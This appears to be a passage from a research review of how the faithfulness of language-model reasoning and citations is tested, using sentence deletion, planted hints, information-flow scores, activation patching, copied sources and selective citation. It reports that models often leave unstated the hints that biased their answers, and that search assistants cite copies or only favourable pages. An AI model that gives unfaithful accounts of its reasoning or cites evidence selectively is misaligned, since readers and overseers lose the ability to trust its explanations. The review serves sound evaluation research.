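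Researchers still use these tests. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose early answering and dots as their main measures in *CASE* because a 2025 comparison had found them among the most reliable. Basu and Chakraborty ran a similar test on 16 newer models, including closed ones, deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and also tested whether a single sentence was enough to recover the answer. The table gives some of their results on school mathematics problems.

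| Model | Answer changed after deleting a sentence | One sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Nemotron-Ultra's answers depended heavily on its steps, but only 43 percent of the answers were correct. The result for Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. It solved 96 percent of the problems with reasoning and 2 percent without, so the reasoning as a whole was essential, although almost no single sentence was. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and conclude that the individual steps are arbitrary. The steps may instead repeat one another, so that the remaining ones make up for any that is missing. It is also unclear how one sentence could be enough for a model that nearly always fails without reasoning,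 unless the model reasoned afresh during the test. If it did, deleting sentences provides little evidence of how it reached its first answer.

### Planted hints

Other tests change the question and let the model write its own reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on prompts that pushed them towards a wrong answer. Some prompts included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and others included an answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and only 1 of 426 explanations for the biased answers mentioned the bias.

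One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With a normal prompt, Claude 1.0 explained that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the examples in the prompt favoured (A), it wrote that the phrase is uncommon in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and chose "implausible" (option A).

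Newer models, trained to reason at length, mention hints more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence in 59 percent of the cases where the hint had affected its answer, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Anthropic ran a similar test the same year, with both correct and wrong hints, and reported in the post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hints it used 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent.

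How often a model acknowledges using a hint depends on the hint as well as the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A rate measured with one kind of hint is therefore hard to generalize to other kinds.

Hint tests treat the hint as the evidence and measure whether it changes the probability of the answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint affected the answer but goes unmentioned, the reasoning left out a cause, but the model may still have used the reasoning. For instance, the worked examples may have led Claude 1.0 to write that Rooney's shot belonged to another sport, and that sentence may then have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection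 and tests it by replacing the reasoning with three dots in cases that a hint test has classed as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the reasoning even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

A model's explanation can be sound even when a hint in the prompt determined its answer. Turpin and colleagues describe a puzzle that asks whether someone following a list of directions returns to the starting point. Without a hint, Claude 1.0 correctly traced the route back to the start and answered yes. With a hint towards "no", it traced the same route but answered no, pointing out that the person now faced a different way. Both readings of "return to the starting point" are defensible, and an entailment check would probably pass both explanations. Only comparing the responses with and without the hint shows that the hint determined which reading the model used.

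### Information that bypasses the reasoning

Designing a new hint for every task is laborious, and it finds only the influences that the evaluator thought of. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a general test. If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the question that matters to the answer should pass through the reasoning. *CASE* states the same idea as an equation:

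P(answer | question, reasoning) = P(answer | reasoning)

Once the reasoning is known, the question should make no further difference to the answer. This is a demanding standard. For example, "The drug must be cisplatin" is a good last step, but a reader needs the options in the question to turn it into "option D".

Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the question adds nothing to it, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. To measure necessity, they stop the model from reading its reasoning while it writes the answer, and calculate

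necessity = Σ P(a | question, reasoning) × log [P(a | question, reasoning) / P(a | question)]

The ratio in brackets is R, with the reasoning as the evidence and the question as background, so the score is an average of log R over the possible answers a. In the completeness score, the denominator becomes P(a | reasoning), and a score near 0 is good. A second version of each score uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the question or the reasoning.

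To validate the scores, Jia and colleagues used science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient scores and the sufficiency score also ranked Qwen3 as more faithful, but the necessity score above ranked it as less faithful. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the gradients. But the test compares only two models, so a meaningless score would have had a 50 percent chance of matching the judges' ranking. Acknowledging a hint is also closer to completeness than to necessity, so a good measure of necessity might rank the models differently.

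*CASE* uses the same idea to train models. It fine-tunes a model on altered examples, such as the same question with different reasoning and a different answer, and then blocks the model's access to the question while it writes the answer. Faithfulness scores were on average 37 percent higher than those of the best earlier methods. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the method trains the model to change its answer when the reasoning changes, and the tests mostly measure whether it does.

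Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at dependence between the steps as well. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies it, which they call its semantic support. They then divide the step's total dependence on earlier reasoning into two parts:

log [P(step | all earlier steps) / P(step | question)] = log [P(step | support) / P(step | question)] + log [P(step | all earlier steps) / P(step | support)]

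Each term is a log R, and the framework uses their averages. The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on the steps stated as grounds for it, and the second measures its dependence on the other steps. If the probability of "closed" is 0.2 given the question, 0.8 with the supporting steps and 0.96 with all the steps, the total is 1.57, of which 0.18, or about 12 percent, counts as unfaithful.

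The second dimension is efficiency, the share of dependence that falls on steps leading to the answer rather than on detours. A model can follow a detour faithfully, or reach its answer directly without disclosing that it also relied on other steps. In tests on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, unfaithful answers tended to be less certain, but neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

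This method may classify some harmless dependence as unfaithful. Using a word in one step makes it more likely to appear in later steps, so a step's wording can depend on earlier steps even when its content doesn't.

### Changing the model's internal state

Two studies from September 2026 intervene inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They have a model answer a question directly and then again after reasoning, and find the features that are active both times at the point where it gives the answer. They remove these shared features from the direct run and measure

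Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

This is another difference measure. Across five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, removing shared features lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of random ones. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. Large drops were only 8 percent more common among cases with above-average overlap than in general. Some influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

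Δp can be high even if the model never uses its reasoning. A model that ignored every step and answered the same way with and without reasoning would have the same features active in both runs, and removing them would damage the answer. A high Δp therefore shows that the model relies on the same concepts in both runs, but not that the reasoning supplied them. The study also leaves out questions on which reasoning changed the answer, where it most clearly had an effect.

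Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, test individual steps more directly. They ask the model to look up a chain of two to six facts about invented words and write down each intermediate result. For each step, they also write a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step has a different result and leads to a different, known answer. They then use activation patching to copy the model's internal state at the new result into the same place in the original run. If the model is using the step, its answer should switch to the one they predicted.

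In Qwen3-4B, this happened 76.9 percent of the time. Inserting the same state at a random place produced the predicted answer 11.3 percent of the time. The original run never gives the predicted answer, so the share of runs that switch to it equals the difference measure for that answer, with the altered step as the evidence.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared this with the usual method, editing the step's text, which switched the answer 88.2 percent of the time. On matched cases, the gap between the methods was 11.4 percentage points. It was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for two-fact questions and 6.6 for six-fact questions. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their steps, so its results are best read as upper limits.

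The true overstatement may be smaller than 11 points. The answer certainly depends on the fact in the prompt, but changing the model's internal representation of that fact worked in only 83 percent of cases, so the technique sometimes fails when the dependence is real. The technique also alters the model's state at only one layer, leaving the original word in the text and in earlier layers. Editing the text changes all of these at once.

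The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and its rate fell from 68.4 percent with two facts to 29.7 percent with six. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 percent throughout. Both models are small, and looking up invented words is much simpler than most real reasoning.

### When the model could answer without reasoning

If a model already gives the right answer a high probability, writing out its reasoning can raise that probability only slightly, however good the reasoning is. This is another instance of the problem of old evidence. Suppose a model's reasoning is equally sound on two multiple-choice questions, and after reasoning it gives the right answer to each a probability of 0.99. Without reasoning, it gives 0.97 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one, which is chance with four options. The reasoning therefore raises the probability by 0.02 on the easy question and by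 0.74 on the hard one.

| Measure | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| log R | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Average log R over all options | 0.009 | 1.32 |

If the reasoning were the marked text, comprehensiveness would be close to 0 for the easy question, as would the total information gain and Jia and colleagues' necessity score. The early answering and dots tests would also show no effect, because removing the reasoning would not change the answer. When all the dependence on earlier steps is tiny, a slight error can greatly change the unfaithful share in Liu, Zhang and Lei's measure, because the share is one very small number divided by another. An ideal ARES check would give both chains the same high score, because it doesn't test whether the model can answer without the reasoning.

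Switching to LR or Z would not solve the problem. For the easy question, LR is about 3 and Z is 0.67, so both show some effect, but small errors distort both when the probabilities are this close to 1. Both also measure what the reasoning adds for this model, not for a reader.

The results on ARC Easy fit this pattern. The old Anthropic model answered 96 percent of the questions correctly with or without reasoning, and its early-answering score was only 0.02. Ability can also distort comparisons between models. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion. They call the larger model's reasoning less faithful, but that model could also answer more of the questions without reasoning. Anthropic's hint test also used tasks on which the models didn't need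 to reason, a limitation noted in the post about the test.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by first asking each question without allowing any reasoning, then using only the questions the model gets wrong to test whether its answers depend on its reasoning. This doesn't show whether the model uses its reasoning on easy questions, because deleting the steps, like deleting a cited page, can only show whether the model needed them.

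Replacing a step with different content works better, because a model that follows its steps should then give a different answer even if it could have answered correctly without them. Lanham and colleagues found that adding mistakes changed more answers than early answering did on every question set, including ARC Easy. But a model that can answer correctly without the steps may reject the mistake, as it may reject a false date on a cited page, and the test would then count the reasoning as unused. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use invented words so that the model can't recognise a wrong result from memory. But their prompts contain all the facts, so a capable enough model could find the answer without writing any steps.

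## Several sources, copied sources and selected sources

Whether three links support a sentence better than one depends on how the pages are related and on what the system found but did not cite, though three look more convincing either way.

### How support adds up

Likelihood ratios multiply when two sources are independent given the claim and also given its negation. For someone who already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one source would then not change how likely the other was. In symbols, P(e₁ and e₂|h) = P(e₁|h) × P(e₂|h), and the same equation holds with ¬h in place of h. Dividing one equation by the other gives

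LR of both = LR of e₁ × LR of e₂

so the weights of evidence (log LR) add.

The guidebook from earlier sections has an LR of 9 and raises the probability that the museum closes on Mondays from 0.5 to 0.9. If a second guidebook's author checked the closing day independently, that book may also have an LR of 9. Together, the two books would raise the odds from 1 to 81, a posterior of 0.988. But if the second author copied the entry from the first book, the second book would contain it whether or not the museum closes on Mondays. For someone who has read the first book, the copy has an LR of 1, and the posterior stays at 0.9.

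A more general rule covers both cases:

LR of both = LR of e₁ × P(e₂|h and e₁) / P(e₂|¬h and e₁)

Suppose an author who checks the closing day writes "closed on Mondays" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false, and there is an even chance that the second author copied the first. Given the first entry, the probability that the second matches it is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false. The second entry therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and the posterior probability is 0.94.

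Sources can also support a claim more strongly together than separately. The two pages about Lake Arn and Lake Bell have LRs of 2.3 and 0.67 on their own, but together they prove the claim.

When sources are partly dependent, adding more of them soon adds little independent evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses a simple model in which every pair of observations has the same correlation, ρ, and n observations are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred observations are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten. The same problem affects teams of AI agents. Kawada and Kellis note that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or tool may provide much less than three messages' worth of independent information.

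Errors in the likelihood ratios multiply too. If a judge gives each of three independent pages a likelihood ratio of 9 when the correct value is 3, the final odds are 27 times too high.

The other measures don't combine as simply, even when the sources are independent:

| Measure | First guidebook | Second guidebook, after the first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 0.088 | 0.488 |
| R | 1.8 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
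| Z | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| LR | 9 | 9 | 81 |

On its own, the second guidebook would also have a D of 0.4 and an R of 1.8. Adding the two Ds would put the posterior at 1.3, and multiplying the two Rs would put it at 1.62, both impossible. Multiplying the Rs would work if the guidebooks were independent for someone who did not know whether the claim was true. But two books whose entries both depend on the museum's real closing day tend to agree, so finding one entry makes the other more likely. An evaluator who scores citations one at a time can therefore add their weights of evidence if the sources are independent, but cannot add their differences or multiply their ratios.

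### Copies in the news and in AI answers

News outlets often publish the same text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The articles were a sample of about 28 percent of a larger collection, so the search missed many copies whose match was outside the sample. Among 150 matched pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as paywall notices, but removing such text before the search left the overall share at 18.9 percent.

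Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. The models read news reports that made a claim about an invented person and said whether the claim was true. The table shows how often they accepted false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
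|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

If a model has information that the reports are copies, it should accept the claim about as often as it does after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted it far more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and rejected every claim, including the true ones, as if copying were evidence that a story is false. None of these models is recent, so newer ones may do better.

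When the three identical reports appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance rate fell from 90 to 55 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 to 50 percent. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious. They also cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues that found that models prefer institutional sources, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

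Search assistants also cite copies of the same source as if they were separate support. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had already passed a correctness check. They checked whether each answer's main claim had a valid citation, whether it had several, and whether the cited pages traced back to at least two independent origins, which they call evidence roots. Later checks covered how the answer handled conflicting sources. In 85 answers (33 percent), the cited pages were not independent. Another 32 answers (12.5 percent) failed to mention a conflict between sources, and 85 passed every check.

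The audit stopped checking an answer at its first failure, so only 144 answers reached the check for conflicts. Of those, 32 (22 percent) failed it, and some of the answers that failed earlier may also have missed conflicts. The figures describe a single service. A score that compares each page with the claim separately would not detect either fault.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for passing more of these checks. On 512 questions with a fixed set of retrieved pages, its average score rose from 2.8 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The number of answers that failed for lack of a valid citation fell from 186 to 20, but the number that failed on independence rose from 123 to 172. One likely reason is that a model can't cite an independent source if the search didn't return one.

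Some metrics count extra sources as unnecessary. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures "source necessity", the share of listed sources that belong to the smallest set that can support all the supported statements. Deep research systems scored between 5.5 and 87.5 percent. A second guidebook would count as unnecessary whether its author had copied the entry or checked it, even though a checked entry cuts the chance that the claim is false from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

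### The requirement of total evidence

Carnap held that people who apply probabilities to a real decision should base them on everything they know, a rule called the requirement of total evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that without this rule, two arguments with true premises can make opposite conclusions almost certain. For example, nearly all museums in a town might close on Mondays, while nearly all buildings run by its council open every day. If the council runs one of the museums, the first fact alone makes it almost certain that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the second alone makes it almost certain that it is open. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should bother to collect more evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the expected benefit.

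An answer can violate this requirement even if every citation in it is accurate. Suppose a system retrieves six independent pages about the museum, three with an LR of 9 and three with an LR of 1/9. The ratios cancel, so the probability that the museum closes on Mondays stays at 0.5. If the answer cites only the three favourable pages, a reader who assumes they are all the evidence will multiply the odds by 729 and get a probability of 0.999. If each of those pages states the claim outright, citation recall and precision will still be perfect. To notice the omission, an evaluator has to see the uncited pages, as CiteBench's annotators did.

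DeepTRACE measures one-sidedness on 168 debate questions. An answer counts as one-sided if it does not contain statements on both sides. In August 2025, 55 percent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, compared with 95 percent from Copilot's Think Deeper mode. The rates for three other deep research systems were in between.

This measure covers only the text of the answer, so it doesn't show whether the systems found opposing pages and left them out. A one-sided answer may also be right if the evidence is one-sided. However, many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", leaned towards one answer, and the systems may have followed the wording. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 wrote one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, and the evidence can't justify both answers.

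### One agreeing page out of ten

Readers who know that a system chose its citations can allow for this. Suppose each page on a topic agrees with a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, independently of the other pages. A page picked in advance has an LR of 9 if it agrees. But an agent that reads ten pages and cites one that agrees has shown only that at least one of the ten agreed. The probability of this is

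1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 1 if the claim is true

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if the claim is false

so the LR is about 1.5. The effect grows with the number of pages:

| Pages read | Chance of finding an agreeing page if the claim is false | LR | Posterior, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

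Citing more pages helps, but less than it appears to. If the agent reads ten pages and cites three whenever at least three agree, the three citations have a combined LR of about 14, not 729.

These numbers apply to a reader who sees only the citations. An evaluator who also knows how the other pages came out can judge the claim much better, because the answer and its single citation could look the same whether all ten pages agreed or only the cited one did. If all ten agreed, the LR is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the other nine disagreed, the LR is 9 × (1/9)⁹, or about one in 43 million, which is overwhelming evidence against the claim.

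The LR also depends on the agent's stopping rule. If the agent stops at the first page that agrees, the LR is 9 when that is the first page it read, 1 when it is the second, and 1/9 when it is the third. But if all ten pages copy one original, they all agree or all disagree, so choosing among them leaves the LR at 9. The calculation therefore depends on the number of independent pages rather than links.

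Real agents don't choose pages at random, since what they read first affects what they search for next and when they stop. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a public deep research agent on 36 debate topics, each with a fixed pool of documents. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Each search ran twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing ones ranked first. The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. In 49 percent of runs, this average was in a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the average of the whole pool.

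To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues give more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to pick. Suppose a pool has one page for a claim (score 1) and one against it (score −1). The agent opens only one page, and 90 percent of the time it picks the favourable one. The average score of what it reads is 0.8, but the pool's average is 0. Dividing each score by twice its page's chance of selection gives about 0.56 for the favourable page and −5 for the other. Over many runs, these corrected scores average 0 (0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5, allowing for rounding), which matches the pool, but the score from any one run is far off.

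The full method, CESS, therefore starts from a model's predictions for all the documents and applies only part of the correction. If the agent could never have opened some of the documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single number.

On the debate topics, CESS reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 and the share of wrong categories from 49 to 31 percent. But the predictions alone, without anything the agent had read, had an error of 0.24 and 33 percent wrong categories, so they account for most of the improvement. The evidence for the full method is stronger on 200 medical review questions, where CESS had an error of 0.158, compared with 0.174 for the average of the documents read and 0.257 for the predictions alone.

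The pool's average isn't the probability that the claim is true. Two favourable pages give the same average as twenty, and five copies of a page count five times unless the evaluator gives them less weight, which Xiao and colleagues allow for.

### Evidence that would appear anyway

*Phantom Evidence* extends the argument from selected pages to generated material. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare how often a result looks convincing when it is genuine with how often it does when it is not:

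LR = P(convincing|genuine) / P(convincing|not genuine)

Genuine results usually look convincing, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio (LR) is close to 1 and the strength of the evidence depends on the denominator, the probability that a baseless result looks convincing. Developers train generative models to produce text and images that people find plausible, so the models can produce convincing but baseless results, which pushes the LR towards 1. Polishing the output can't strengthen the evidence, because it adds no new information about the world.

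Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. They suppose that a reconstruction looks realistic 95 percent of the time when it reflects the scan and 90 percent of the time when it comes from the image generator alone. Realism therefore has a likelihood ratio (LR) of only 1.06. A harder test is whether the reconstruction identifies the correct image among 100. If a reconstruction that reflects the scan passes 90 percent of the time and one that doesn't passes 1 percent of the time, the LR is 90.

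Repeated attempts make a false claim more likely to seem supported. If one attempt looks convincing with probability γ when the claim is false, at least one of m independent attempts does so with probability 1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ. The ten-page calculation uses the same formula, with γ = 0.1 and m = 10.

"Phantom evidence" is the difference between how strong an observer thinks the evidence is and how strong it really is. The observer thinks the system picked its result from a huge number of possibilities, when it can produce only a few kinds of output. In one example, the observer imagines a million possibilities and a likelihood ratio of 900,000. But one attempt in 50 would look convincing anyway, and the researchers made 20 attempts, so the real ratio is 2.7.

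The central step is sound, since something that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true can't be evidence for it. In the experiment with invented people, the models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so a verdict of "true" had an LR close to 1, even from a model that accepted 90 percent of the claims.

But generated material isn't always weak evidence. A model asked to argue that the museum closes on Mondays will write a fluent argument whether or not that is true, so its text has an LR of about 1. If someone asks the same model which day the museum closes, it might answer "Monday" 90 percent of the time when that is true and 10 percent when it is false, which would give that answer an LR of 9, the same as the guidebook. Kamitani and Shirakawa make a similar exception for computer-checked proofs, because a false proof would fail the check. Their argument counts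 against treating fluency or realism as evidence, whether a person or a model produced the material.

Citations also give readers some protection. A guidebook printed before the model wrote its answer keeps its own LR, reduced only by selection, even if the model could easily have written the opposite. The protection is weaker when the cited page was easy to produce. For example, anyone can publish a post claiming to have won a hot-dog championship, even one that never took place.

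The size of the phantom is less useful than the LR because it depends on how many possibilities the observer has in mind. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the size is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. People who read a cited answer probably don't have a number of possibilities in mind, and an evaluator can measure the LR without one.

To do this, they recommend negative controls, which means running the whole procedure on cases where the claim is false. For a search agent, an evaluator could submit 100 true claims and 100 similar false ones, and count how often the agent returns a page that seems to support the claim. If it does so for 98 of the true claims and 65 of the false ones, finding a supporting page has an LR of about 1.5. The false claims have to be plausible, because an agent that finds no support for absurd claims may still find some for believable errors. This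 LR is an average over many claims, so it doesn't measure how strong the evidence from any one page is.

### What an evaluator has to record

Each of these corrections requires information that the finished answer leaves out.

| Correction | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Discounting copies | The text, date and owner of each page, and any news agency or press release behind it |
| Applying total evidence | Every page the system opened, including the ones it did not cite |
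| Allowing for selection | The number of independent pages read, how many agreed, and the rules for citing and stopping |
| Reweighting documents, as in CESS | The full pool of documents, and the agent's probabilities of choosing each one and of continuing the search |
| Running negative controls | The ability to run the whole system again on true and false claims |

A page's origins are the hardest to establish. Metales and colleagues' text comparison matched 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. A second test, which checks for names, dates and figures absent from the earlier article, caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it identified only 17 percent of the pairs that human journalists had written from the same source, because journalists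 usually add details of their own. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the text alone, and should also save agency credits and links to press releases.

Uncited results are easier to save, but companies don't always disclose them. DeepTRACE counts listed sources that the answer never cites as a fault, because they make the answer seem more thorough than it is. Such sources made up as much as 66 percent of one system's list. But the same list is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what the system left out.

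Logs can also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, but suggests that the logs listed only the pages the model cited. Many of its answers also linked to pages missing from the log. With a log like this, an evaluator can't tell whether only the cited page out of ten agreed with the answer or all ten did. The evaluator can still run a negative control, which requires only the answers and their links.
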